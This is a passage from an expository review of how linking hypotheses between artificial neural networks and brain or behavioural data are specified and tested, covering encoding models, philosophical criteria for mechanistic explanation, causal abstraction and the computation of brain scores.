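# Linking hypotheses between artificial neural networks and human cognition: how they are specified and tested

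## What a linking hypothesis is

A linking hypothesis is a statement of which numbers in an artificial neural network correspond to which states of the brain or mind, and by what rule. An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple computing elements, and training adjusts the connections between them until the network performs some task. Neuroscientists and cognitive scientists use such networks as models of how people and other animals recognise objects, find their way, understand sentences and make choices. Because a network contains only numbers, researchers need a linking hypothesis before they can test it as a model of the brain or mind.

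The best-known case comes from vision. In monkeys and humans, information about an object's identity passes through the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas that runs from V1 through V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar, 2026) reviews the evidence that IT supports rapid recognition of objects at the centre of gaze. This evidence shows that IT activity predicts how people categorise images and that IT has a causal influence on categorisation. Engineers have separately trained networks to name the objects in photographs. Both systems get from image to object in stages, so one might loosely say that a late layer of such a network is like IT.

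Storrs and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*, set out the parts of a network. A unit takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function f. Its output, the activation, is

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

which one can think of as the firing rate of an idealised neuron. Units sit in layers, each feeding the next, and a deep network has more than one layer between input and output. The weights usually start as small random numbers. During training, a cost function measures how far the outputs lie from the desired ones, and an algorithm nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the cost. Whatever the training is set up to improve is the training objective. Naming objects correctly is one objective; predicting the next character of a text, which needs no labels, is another.

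As it stands, the sentence "this layer is like IT" rules nothing out, since any two systems that respond to images resemble each other in some respect. It becomes testable once its author fixes four things. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, fixed all of them:

1. The model part. They used the top layer, with 1,250 outputs, of a four-layer network that they had selected for its skill at object recognition and not for any resemblance to neural data.
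2. The human state or measure (here a monkey stands in for the human). They recorded the responses of 168 sites in IT to 5,760 images of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables, each on an unrelated background.
3. The mapping function. For each site they used linear regression to find the weighted sum of model outputs, b₁a₁ + … + bₙaₙ, that best matched the site's responses to a sample of the images.
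4. The criterion of success. They asked how much of the explainable variance (the variation in a site's responses that is not measurement noise) the weighted sum predicted on other images. The answer was 48.5 percent, nearly double the figure for the best earlier models.

Changing any one of the four parts changes the hypothesis. Researchers often use the data to choose the model part, although it looks the easiest to specify. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, which links a network to monkey recordings, scores every layer against V4 and IT and picks the best. The best layer for IT was conv5_1, but the later analyses used a neighbouring layer that was smaller and fitted about as well. This is reasonable practice, but "some layer of this network corresponds to IT" is a weaker claim than one that names the layer in advance.

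The mapping function needs the most care because it is a second model with its own parameters. *Beyond linear regression* (2022) separates the model of brain function, which researchers normally build without neural data, from the mapping model, which they fit to connect that first model to neural data. A regression with hundreds of adjustable weights can reproduce almost any set of responses it was fitted to, so only its predictions on held-out data, meaning stimuli not used in the fit, count for much. The result also depends on the kind of mapping allowed, since a network may fail a strict test that matches each unit to one neuron but pass a lenient one that allows any weighted sum of units. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) treats the choice of mapping as unsettled and says a mapping should be flexible enough to predict accurately and strict enough to tell different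 systems apart.

A fit of 48.5 percent is hard to interpret without a comparison. Yamins and colleagues also tested a hypothetical observer with perfect knowledge of every object's category, and it predicted IT significantly less well than the network did. Category labels alone therefore cannot account for the fit. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) requires more tests for language. Model features must predict held-out data better than strong control features do, reproduce the pattern of agreement between one brain and another, and lose predictive power selectively when the experimenter removes the mechanism thought to matter. Results that pass these tests must also compare well with the reliability of the brain data. The controls could explain that paper's language-model result, which might have counted as a success under a more lenient criterion.

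### What the measurements measure

No instrument measures the state of IT directly. A fine electrode inside the cortex picks up the electrical pulses, or spikes, of one neuron or a few neighbours, and in most studies an array of these electrodes covers at most a few hundred sites. The monkeys in Sörensen and colleagues' study had two or three arrays each and simply held their gaze while images appeared for a tenth of a second each. In people, epilepsy surgeons sometimes place larger electrodes on the surface of the cortex. Each one records the summed activity of many thousands of cells with millisecond precision, but only where the patient's treatment requires electrodes.

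Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no surgery and covers the whole brain. It measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity by several seconds. Its smallest unit of measurement, the voxel, is a block of tissue commonly two or three millimetres across that holds hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. A link from a layer to a set of voxels is therefore a claim about local averages, and it could hold even if no unit in the layer behaved like any neuron in the area. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors outside the head to detect the faint magnetic fields from currents in large groups of neurons. It tracks activity by the millisecond but locates it only roughly. Electroencephalography (EEG) does much the same with voltages on the scalp.

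The other measures are behavioural: the errors people make, how long they take to respond, and how similar they judge two things to be. Here too, the result can depend on how fine-grained the comparison is. Storrs and Kriegeskorte report a 2018 experiment by Rajalingham and colleagues in which networks predicted which object categories monkeys and humans confuse, but failed to predict which particular images cause the confusion.

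### Brindley, Teller and the direction of inference

The idea long predates these networks. In a 1960 book, the physiologist Giles Brindley asked what a person's report of a sensation can prove about the nervous system. He argued that words for sensations and words for physiology belong to different realms of discourse, so any argument from one to the other needs an explicit bridging statement, which he called a psychophysical linking hypothesis. The only general statement he found rigorous enough to accept was that if two stimuli send physically indistinguishable signals from the sense organs to the brain, the person's reports cannot distinguish the sensations either.

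The vision scientist Davida Teller found that standard too strict to describe what her colleagues did. *Linking Propositions* (1984; reprinted in Noe and Thompson's *Vision and Mind*, 2002) defines a linking proposition as a claim that a particular mapping, or a principle of mapping, holds between perceptual and physiological states. Teller sorted the general propositions into five families. Identity propositions link identical neural states to identical sensations, and Similarity propositions link similar states to similar sensations. Mutual Exclusivity propositions link sensations that never occur together, such as red and green at the same spot, to neural states that are supposed to exclude one another. Simplicity propositions link simple sensations to simple neural signals; Teller thought them intuitively appealing but weak, because people disagree about what is simple. Analogy propositions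 are looser: if the physiological data look like the perceptual data, the former explain the latter.

Colour vision shows why the direction of the inference matters. The human eye has three kinds of cone, the receptors for daylight vision, and each cone's output depends only on how many photons it absorbs. A pure yellow light and the right mixture of red and green can produce the same three outputs. The two lights must then look the same by Brindley's principle, and they do. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. We can also safely infer from the principle that if a person can tell two lights apart, the signals from the cones must differ.

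The third inference, from equal sensations to equal neural states, does not follow. Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon (2013), in *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*, give the example of central achromatopsia, the loss of colour vision through brain damage. Two lights may look the same to such a patient even though the cones respond to them differently, because the difference is lost at a later stage. The mapping from neural states to sensations can therefore be many-to-one, but not one-to-many. Teller kept a narrower version of the inference, because it had led earlier scientists from the existence of metamers to the correct idea that the eye has only a few types of receptor. In her version, if two stimuli look the same, their signals must have become indistinguishable somewhere at or before the neurons that directly underlie perception. She also accepted that noise makes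 exact identity useless in practice, so "identical" has to mean statistically indistinguishable over many trials.

The same asymmetry applies to networks. As Storrs and Kriegeskorte note, two stimuli that produce identical responses inside a model should look identical to a person, and if they look different, the model has failed. But a network and a person can both answer "chair" without having reached the answer through similar states.

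Most claims that a network layer resembles a brain area belong to Teller's Analogy family, and her objections to the textbook explanation of Mach bands apply to them fairly well. Mach bands are illusory light and dark stripes at the two ends of a gradual change in brightness. Textbooks attributed them to retinal cells whose firing peaks and dips in about the right places. Teller asked whether the match held for other brightness effects, whether the cells were uniform enough to carry such a pattern, and how the pattern survived later stages of processing. She argued that without answers, the similarity between the firing pattern and the perceived brightness was not yet an explanation. She did think specific links could be tested. To test a claim that people perceive X whenever certain neurons are in certain states, researchers would collect the widest possible range of stimuli that produce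 X, and an equally varied range that do not, and check the neurons in both cases.

### Marr's levels and the kinds of link

A more basic reason that two systems can match in one respect and differ in another is that they can be described at different levels. David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that any information-processing device has to be understood at three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. The top level is the problem the device solves and why that is the right problem. The register adds because addition fits our rules about bills, under which buying nothing costs nothing and the order of the goods does not change the total. The middle level is how the device solves the problem, which includes a way of representing the numbers, such as Arabic numerals, and an algorithm, such as adding from the right and carrying. The bottom level is the physical implementation. A child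 adding with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as a register full of transistors, though the hardware is very different. Marr and Poggio's earlier *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* described four levels, separating the mechanisms that carry out an algorithm from the hardware.

Marr's levels constrain each other only loosely, so agreement about the problem being solved does not settle which algorithm solves it. For example, Marr and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for recovering depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes, both based on the same account of the problem. Algorithms that solve the same problem tend to fail in different ways when conditions are poor, so experiments on human perception could distinguish between the two. The results counted against the first algorithm and favoured the second.

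Researchers link networks to minds at several levels. The most literal link pairs a single unit with a single neuron. Yamins and colleagues matched each recording site to a weighted mixture of units, and did not claim a one-to-one link. Teller's remark about cones suggests that such a link is not established just because a unit and a neuron both respond most to the same thing, such as faces. A cone most sensitive to light of 570 nanometres is not a detector of 570-nanometre light, since a brighter light of another wavelength produces the same output.

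The link from layer to area is more common. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) states a strong form of it, in which each layer corresponds to a well-defined brain area and each area to a layer, in the same order. Because the order must match, the hypothesis would be in doubt if late layers predicted V4 best and early layers predicted IT best, even if all the scores were high. A related hypothesis links depth in the network to processing time in the brain, so early layers should match MEG signals from soon after an image appears and later layers should match later signals. This requires an extra assumption, because a network without feedback loops has no time course beyond a single sweep from input to output.

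Other researchers link the training objective to the function of a brain system. Sörensen and colleagues applied this idea to learning in adult animals. They trained three monkeys to tell eight objects apart and compared their IT with that of three untrained monkeys. At the typical recording site, selectivity for the objects was 63 percent higher in the trained group. They then trained networks on the same task with several learning rules. Rules that adjusted the internal layers step by step to improve performance produced changes similar to those in IT. The hypothesis could have failed this test, since earlier work gave reason to expect that IT would stay fixed and that all the learning would happen downstream. The finding supports the idea that IT changes as if to improve performance, but it does not establish that neurons compute the adjustments as the networks do.

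Finally, some links connect a model's output to behaviour, and a single model can have many of them. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, take the example of a language model that solves visual reasoning puzzles rewritten as grids of digits. One researcher might ask it for the answer and compare its accuracy with people's. Another might use surprisal, a measure of how improbable each candidate answer is under the model, and a third might use the number of words of reasoning it produces as a stand-in for human response time. A good fit under one of these links may disappear under another, so the fit depends on both the model and the link. Even a model that fit under all of them would only be matching behaviour, which systems built very differently from a brain can also predict. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) therefore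 asks that a network match people in neural data as well as behaviour, ideally under the brain's physical limits, such as those on energy use and wiring length.

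## When a model part counts as corresponding to a brain part

A model can reproduce what a system does without sharing any of its workings. Craver (2006) gives two examples in *When mechanistic models explain*. Ptolemy's models trace the paths of the planets but do not explain why the planets move that way. A machine made of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, can play tic-tac-toe, yet nobody believes that its gears explain how people play. Philosophers and neuroscientists have tried to say what a model needs beyond reproducing what a system does. Their answers determine how much a researcher commits to by claiming that a layer corresponds to IT.

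### Mapping a model onto a mechanism

The usual starting point is the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M, which comes from Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*. A mechanism, in this sense, is a set of parts whose organised activity produces some phenomenon. A model explains the phenomenon if it meets two conditions:

- (a) The variables in the model correspond to identifiable parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism.
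- (b) The dependencies among those variables correspond to causal relations among the parts.

A model that fails these conditions may still describe the phenomenon accurately, and may even predict it.

Condition (b) is easy to overlook when the model is a neural network. Suppose one regression predicts V4 responses from one layer, and another predicts IT responses from a later layer. Both results bear on condition (a), but condition (b) requires that V4 drive IT in roughly the way the earlier layer drives the later one, and the two separate regressions do not test that.

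Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues that some good explanations in neuroscience do not fit 3M, and Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, finds further difficult cases in computational neuroscience. The philosopher Frances Egan defends function-theoretic explanation, in which the theorist identifies a mathematical function that the system computes and shows how computing it, in the system's normal environment, amounts to exercising the capacity being explained. Egan thinks this can explain the capacity even if nobody knows how neurons carry out the computation. If she is right, a network might explain something about object recognition without any of its layers matching a brain area. But a researcher who says that a particular layer corresponds to IT is claiming a mapping and has to defend it.

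### Models that run, and mappings that animals share

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) keep the 3M requirement and add two more, calling the result 3M++. They are answering sceptics who think networks could never be mapped to brains because the parts are too different. For example, network units do not emit spikes, and the usual training algorithms look biologically implausible. Cao and Yamins reply that every description of a brain leaves things out, including those experimenters use. Experimenters average spikes over time windows and repeated trials, and they commonly describe a visual neuron with the same formula that defines a network unit. The formula is only approximate, and Cao and Yamins would replace it if neurophysiologists established a better one.

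Cao and Yamins first add the requirement that the model be a "predictively adequate runnable abstraction". It has to take the same kind of input as the real system, perform the task on new examples, and predict what the real system does. Requiring new examples rules out models that only summarise existing data. Requiring that the model run sets a lower limit on detail. A diagram with one box for V4 and another for IT may be useful for studying connections between areas, but it cannot take in pixels and return the name of an object. The all-knowing observer that Yamins and colleagues tested also fails, but because it is given the answer instead of computing it from the image. Cao and Yamins take its poorer prediction of IT as evidence that having to work from pixels is an important constraint.

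A model can run and accurately predict a system's outputs without being a model of its mechanism. Cao and Yamins describe a seven-layer network that other researchers trained to imitate a detailed biophysical model of a single cortical neuron. The network learned to produce the right outputs from the cell's inputs and did well on held-out data. But the cell does not contain seven subsystems connected in series, and the network's units do not correspond to molecules or groups of molecules. One could describe both systems so coarsely that they matched, but neither description would then contain enough detail to run.

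The second addition concerns how closely the parts have to match. No two monkeys have identical visual systems, and in higher areas one cannot simply pair off their neurons. Cao and Yamins therefore ask what transform class, meaning what set of mapping functions, is needed to predict an area in one animal from the same area in another. A model of that area may then use the same class. For V4 and IT they propose linear maps:

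nᵢᵀ(x) = a₁ᵢn₁ˢ(x) + a₂ᵢn₂ˢ(x) + … + a_Mᵢn_Mˢ(x)

Here nᵢᵀ(x) is the response of neuron i in the target animal T to stimulus x. The terms n₁ˢ(x) to n_Mˢ(x) are the responses of the M neurons in the same area of the source animal S. The weights a₁ᵢ to a_Mᵢ are constants, so the same mixture has to work for every stimulus. To test a model, one puts the units of a layer in place of the source animal's neurons:

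nᵢᵀ(x) ≈ a₁ᵢn₁ᵐᵒᵈᵉˡ(x) + a₂ᵢn₂ᵐᵒᵈᵉˡ(x) + … + a_Mᵢn_Mᵐᵒᵈᵉˡ(x)

with M now the number of units in the layer. This is the kind of regression that Yamins and colleagues used, and the comparison between animals gives it a justification. A weighted mixture of units may seem a poor stand-in for a neuron, but if the proposal is right, one needs the same sort of mixture to relate that neuron to the neurons of another monkey.

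Cao and Yamins give several reasons for choosing linear maps, including an argument they call a heuristic. They picture the visual system as a chain of stages, each with a linear step and a nonlinear one. If the nonlinear steps come in a few simple forms that all members of a species share, two animals can differ only in the linear steps.

They also point out that linear maps are looser than one-to-one matching but still fairly restrictive. If an area has one neuron that responds to feature A and another that responds to feature B, a linear map can produce a neuron whose response is twice the first plus the second, but not one that responds only when exactly one of the two features is present. If IT depends nonlinearly on V4, as most neuroscientists believe, a linear map cannot turn V4 responses into IT responses, so the comparison can distinguish the two areas.

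Another reason to allow linear maps is that invertible ones preserve what later stages can read out linearly. If a linear decoder can classify objects from an area's activity, a decoder with suitably adjusted weights will do equally well after an invertible linear map. Two areas related by such a map therefore support the same performance on any task read out linearly, and Cao and Yamins say that linear maps are essentially the largest class with this property. There is also some empirical support, since under linear maps V4 in one monkey is much closer to V4 in another monkey than to IT in the same monkey.

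None of this shows that linear maps are the right class, and Cao and Yamins do not claim they are. A one-to-one match might work in the retina. In V1, linear maps are probably too loose, because many V1 neurons respond to edges and an arbitrary mixture of edge detectors need not detect edges. Linear maps may also be too loose for IT, which contains large groups of neurons that respond to faces, bodies or places. A linear map can change the proportion of face-selective neurons in ways that would be strange in a real brain. When Cao and Yamins wrote, no single experiment had recorded enough neurons under comparable conditions to settle which class is right, though researchers have since begun to measure the transforms between animals directly.

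The second addition has two consequences. First, the mapping should go both ways, since similarity between two animals does not depend on which one we start from. A regression from model to brain tests only one direction, and a layer with many features that the brain lacks can still score well because the regression can set their weights to zero. Second, the model has to respect the division into areas. A mathematical theorem shows, roughly, that a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can approximate anything a deep network computes. Such a network might perform the task perfectly, but it would have no series of layers to match the succession from V1 to V4 to IT.

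Cao and Yamins conclude that some convolutional networks trained to categorise objects qualify as mechanistic models of the ventral stream. These networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Linear maps predict activity in V1 from their early layers, in V4 from their intermediate layers and in IT from their late layers. Cao and Yamins accept that the predictions are imperfect and expect that better models will need feedback connections.

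Their case is weakest on condition (b). Running the network shows that a chain of simple stages can turn pixels into responses like those in IT, but it does not show that V4 acts on IT as one layer of the network acts on the next. A different set of causal relations might produce much the same responses at each stage, and ruling that out requires changing something and observing the effects.

### Matching the effects of changes

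Causal abstraction makes this a formal requirement. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to say when a detailed system L, such as a neural network, carries out a simpler computation H. It requires two translations: τ turns states of L into states of H, and ω turns interventions on L into interventions on H. An intervention here usually means forcing a variable to take some value. The requirement is that, for every intervention i that ω covers,

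τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where Run gives the values that all the variables take once the computation has finished. So we can intervene on L, let it run and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention first and let H run. We should get the same answer either way.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to indicate whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A simple algorithm for the task has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the objects in the first pair match and 0 if they differ, and B₂ is defined the same way for the second pair. The answer C is 1 if B₁ equals B₂, and 0 otherwise.

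Now take a small network with four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each either 0 or 1. Its first hidden layer has four units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)  
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)  
h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Let p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄. Then p is 0 if the first pair match and 1 if they differ, and q does the same for the second pair. The remaining layers compute

y = |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)

and the network answers "yes" if y is zero or less. (The second term has to be subtracted, or the network would give the wrong answer when both pairs differ.) The linking hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ together correspond to B₁, which is 1 when they are equal, and that h₃ and h₄ correspond to B₂ in the same way. We can test it on the input 1, 1, 0, 1, in which the first pair match and the second differ.

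| Change | Algorithm | Network |
|---|---|---|
| None | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0, so C = 0 | p = 0, q = 1, y = 0.01: "no" |
| Make the second pair count as matching | B₂ becomes 1, so C = 1 | h₃ = h₄ = 0, y = 0: "yes" |
| Make the first pair count as different | B₁ becomes 0, so C = 1 | h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0, y = −1.98: "yes" |

The two systems agree in each of these cases and for the other inputs and changes. Researchers usually insert activations taken from a run of the same network on another input, a swap they call an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

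This is stricter than a correlation, because a unit can carry the right information and play no part in the computation. For example, an extra unit that was active whenever the second pair matched, but had no outgoing connections, would predict B₂ perfectly in a regression. But forcing that unit on or off would never change the network's answer, whereas changing B₂ always changes the algorithm's answer.

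Real networks are seldom this tidy. In earlier work on a network trained on the same task, Geiger and other collaborators could not find separate sets of units that played the roles of B₁ and B₂. They succeeded only after rotating the space of activations, which means describing a layer with new axes, each a weighted mixture of its units. The choice of transform class therefore matters here too, and researchers have again mostly chosen linear maps.

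Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, if one allows any map, one can match any network to any algorithm for the task it solves. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can still lead to every possible output, and that the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's steps.

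Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that this problem also arises in practice. They used Pythia, a family of language models available in several sizes and at many stages of training. In one task, a passage introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and breaks off just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, they obtained an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent even from models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Linear maps came close to perfect agreement only for the fully trained version of a larger model, which could do the task. In this case, at least, restricting the maps to linear ones distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that had not.

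Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They agree that, in a minimal sense, almost any network implements any suitable algorithm, but not that every such claim explains something. A good explanation should also let us predict what the system will do in new circumstances. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by judging sameness within each pair, we would expect the child to cope with arrows pointing up and down. A contrived mapping gives no reason to expect this. Ordinary held-out testing does little to rule out such mappings. Sutter and colleagues measured their accuracies on held-out examples, but these had the same structure as the examples used to fit the map. A better test would use inputs of a different kind.

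When the criterion is applied to the brain, the network is H and the brain is L. If a layer corresponds to IT, then putting IT into a pattern that maps onto a state of the layer should change the monkey's choice in the same way that inserting that state into the layer changes the network's output. Experimenters have far less control over a cortex than over a computer program, so most evidence for linking hypotheses still comes from fits.

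### From a good fit to a shared mechanism

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that researchers often infer too much from those fits. In the reasoning they reconstruct from the literature, researchers assume that if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, it does what humans do, and they conclude from such a correlation that their model does what humans do. The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin think almost nobody would defend the assumption. Researchers have reason to believe the converse, that a model which does what humans do will correlate with human data. Drawing the same conclusion from the converse and a good correlation affirms the consequent, like concluding that it rained because rain makes grass wet and the grass is wet.

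The inference fails because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, a possibility known as multiple realisability. Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks that look identical from outside, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Both tell the time, but opening one does not show how the other works, so it would be a mistake to infer from the clockwork that the digital clock needs winding.

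Guest and Martin also accuse the field of treating successes and failures differently. Engineers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people don't notice, yet a network will classify it as a gibbon. Anyone who believed the first premise would have to conclude from such a failure that the model does not correlate with human data. Researchers usually say instead that the network needs different training or some extra component.

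The argument is sound as a point about deduction, but scientists rarely deduce mechanisms from data. More often they reason from facts to a possible explanation, which philosophers call abduction. Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, give the example of a doctor who diagnoses strep throat from a fever and white spots on the tonsils. Guest and Martin themselves note that abduction has the same logical form as affirming the consequent, so the form alone cannot show that an inference is bad. What matters is how much more likely the evidence is if the explanation is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

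P(shared | fit) = P(fit | shared) × P(shared) / [P(fit | shared) × P(shared) + P(fit | not shared) × P(not shared)]

Here "shared" means that the model and the brain share the mechanism in question, and "fit" means that the model predicts the data well.

Suppose the initial probability of a shared mechanism is 0.2, and a good fit has a probability of 0.9 if the mechanism is shared. If a good fit would have a probability of 0.8 even without a shared mechanism, observing one raises the probability of a shared mechanism only from 0.2 to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.64), or about 0.22. If a good fit would have a probability of only 0.1 without a shared mechanism, observing one raises the probability of a shared mechanism to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. The model's score could be identical in both cases, and the results differ only because models with other mechanisms would be less likely to fit well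 in the second.

Adding more tests of the weaker kind raises the probability only modestly. Five independent good fits, each as uninformative as the first, would raise it from 0.2 to about 0.31. The true gain would usually be smaller, because real tests tend to reuse similar images and regressions and so are seldom independent.

By the same calculation, a poor fit would lower the probability from 0.2 to about 0.11 in the weaker test and to about 0.03 in the stronger one. A researcher should therefore count a failure such as the panda as evidence against a model, but need not discard the model at once.

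Guest and Martin anticipate part of this reply. They agree that claiming a model "may" resemble the brain is a probabilistic inference and need not be fallacious, but they think readers can still draw the stronger conclusion that it does. They add that inference to the best explanation only works if some of the available explanations are good, and that the field may not yet have any good ones. Their second point has some merit, because researchers can't tell from a single model's score whether the figure is 0.8 or 0.1. They have to test models whose mechanisms are known to differ, and until they do, they don't know which of the two calculations applies.

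Multiple realisability is also less of an obstacle than the clock example suggests. The two clocks can show the same time with almost any mechanism inside, so the time reveals little about how they work. They would soon show different times if both were left alone for a month or the battery were removed. Some behaviour is also compatible with fewer mechanisms. Cao and Yamins observe that networks which do well on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, make errors very similar to people's without being trained to make them. The similarity does not extend to which particular images cause confusion. A difficult task narrows the range of possible mechanisms, but we do not know by how much.

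### Whether networks explain the brain

Researchers who agree on how well networks fit the data still disagree about whether networks explain anything. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues (2025) describe the main positions in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* (DNNs are deep neural networks). Some researchers, including Cao and Yamins, regard certain networks as simplified but genuine explanations. Others think that networks only predict which category a person will choose or how a neuron will respond. Colaço and colleagues cite Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, and Yarkoni and Westfall, for this view. People who hold it often complain that networks are unintelligible, so using one to explain the brain means explaining one thing we do not understand by another. On this view, a network could still be useful, for instance by showing which design choices improve performance.

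Colaço and colleagues, including Craver, think the question in their title is badly posed, and they do not take a side. They offer five guidelines for finding out what people disagree about. Under these guidelines, researchers should define explanation, specify what about the brain they want to explain, specify what about the model explains it, say how much explanatory information the model contains, and say what has to be intelligible and to whom.

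Much of the dispute depends on how explanation is defined. The many differences between networks and brains seem disqualifying if an explanation has to describe causal structure accurately, but a rather inaccurate model may be enough if it only has to increase our understanding. The choice of phenomenon also matters, since a model of object recognition need not account for colour vision. Colaço and colleagues see the mismatches with human vision that Bowers and colleagues catalogue as objections to particular models as answers to particular questions, not as evidence that networks cannot provide explanations.

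The third guideline is the most useful one for linking hypotheses. Every model has features that nobody attributes to the brain, such as the number of units in a layer, which no one takes to be the number of neurons in V4. A researcher may also claim that the order of the layers matches the brain without claiming that the learning rule does. Critics should therefore address the features that the researcher does attribute to the brain. Colaço and colleagues cite Sexton and Love, who fed brain activity into a network in place of its own activations. Activity from early visual areas supported the network's performance only when they mapped it to a late layer. This result counts against the claim that successive layers match successive areas, but not against other claims about the network.

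The remaining guidelines limit what we should expect of a network. A network can explain part of a phenomenon without explaining all of it. Neuroscientists already use several models together to explain the action potential, the electrical pulse of a neuron, including models of ion channels and equations for the voltage across the membrane. A person may not understand the network itself, or may understand it but not its regression onto the brain, and these problems need different remedies. What scientists find unintelligible also changes as they get used to it.

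These guidelines should clear up disagreements that come from using words differently, but not empirical disputes. Two researchers who agree that the order of the layers is supposed to match the order of the areas still need evidence about whether it does.

Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues defend the use of networks on different grounds in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*. They draw on the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who held that scientists work within research programmes, each with a core of assumptions that its members do not normally question and a surrounding belt of more specific hypotheses that they test and revise. The core of neuroconnectionism is the idea that artificial neural networks are a good language for theories of how the brain computes. Doerig and colleagues want a model to match behaviour and neural activity, and also to specify the brain's computations,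 cope with natural scenes, start from sensory input instead of labels supplied by people, and show how the computations arise through learning and development. They argue that simple models with a few interpretable parameters cannot do all of this.

One failed prediction does not refute a theory, because a theory yields predictions only in combination with auxiliary assumptions. If a prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone cannot determine which. When astronomers found that planets strayed from the orbits Newton's laws predicted, they kept the laws and considered whether an unseen planet was responsible. For a linking hypothesis, the auxiliary assumptions include the choice of mapping function, the images used in training and the quality of the recordings. A problem with any of these might explain a poor prediction of brain activity.

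Researchers could use this argument to defend any theory indefinitely, so Lakatos judged research programmes by how they develop over time. A progressive programme keeps producing new predictions, some of which turn out to be true, while a degenerating one mostly reconfirms the same few ideas. Doerig and colleagues consider neuroconnectionism highly progressive.

This is a reasonable answer to anyone who wants to abandon networks because current ones fail some test. It also bears on the complaint about pandas and gibbons, since repairing a model after a failure is normal in a productive programme, provided the repaired model then predicts something that nobody used to repair it. But the defence applies to the programme as a whole. Claims about particular layers and areas belong to the protective belt, where even a productive programme may contain many false hypotheses, so each claim needs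 its own evidence.

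## Predicting brain responses from network activations

Most of the evidence that a particular network layer corresponds to a particular brain area comes from encoding models. An encoding model is a regression that uses a network's activations to a stimulus to predict how a neuron or voxel responds to the same stimulus. Its accuracy on held-out data is called the brain score. Most steps in fitting and testing an encoding model involve a choice that can change this score.

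### How to compute a brain score

The experimenter shows a set of images to an animal or a person and records the responses. Yamins and colleagues showed their images to two monkeys and averaged the firing rate at each recording site between 70 and 170 milliseconds after an image appeared. They then ran the same images through the network and recorded the activation of every unit in a layer. With P images and M units, the activations form a table X with P rows and M columns. One neuron's responses form a column y of P numbers, one per image, and the encoding model predicts y as a weighted sum of the columns of X.

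There are usually far more units than images. In Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, the layers range from 1,000 units to more than a million, for an experiment with 62 images. With so many weights, infinitely many solutions fit the training images perfectly, and most of them predict new images badly. Ridge regression chooses among them by penalising large weights:

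β̂ = the β that minimises ‖y − Xβ‖² + α‖β‖²

The first term is the squared error on the training images. The second is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a constant α. The solution is

β̂ = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. For a single unit this reduces to Σxy / (Σx² + α), so a larger α pulls the weight towards zero.

Researchers choose α by testing a range of values. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 networks with fMRI recordings from ten people who watched three-second video clips. They first compressed each layer's activations to 5,919 features. They tried 19 values of α, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁹, and kept the one that best predicted training clips left out of the fit one at a time. They then tested the predictions on 102 clips not used in the fitting. When there is no separate test set, researchers cross-validate.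 They might split the images into ten groups, fit on nine, predict the tenth, and repeat until every group has served as the test set.

Researchers must also choose which layer to use. Höfling and colleagues chose it on the training clips and scored it on the test clips. A researcher who scores fifty layers on the test data and reports the highest score will overstate the fit a little, because that score will be highest partly by chance. Finally, researchers summarise the scores across neurons. Yamins and colleagues took the median over all the sites in an area, which keeps a few unusual sites from dominating but can also hide a minority that the network hardly predicts.

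### Correcting for noise

A neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next, so even a perfect model would not predict the recordings perfectly. Write the measured response as y = s + noise, where s is the average one would get from infinitely many showings. If the noise is unrelated to the model's prediction ŷ, it lowers the correlation by a fixed factor:

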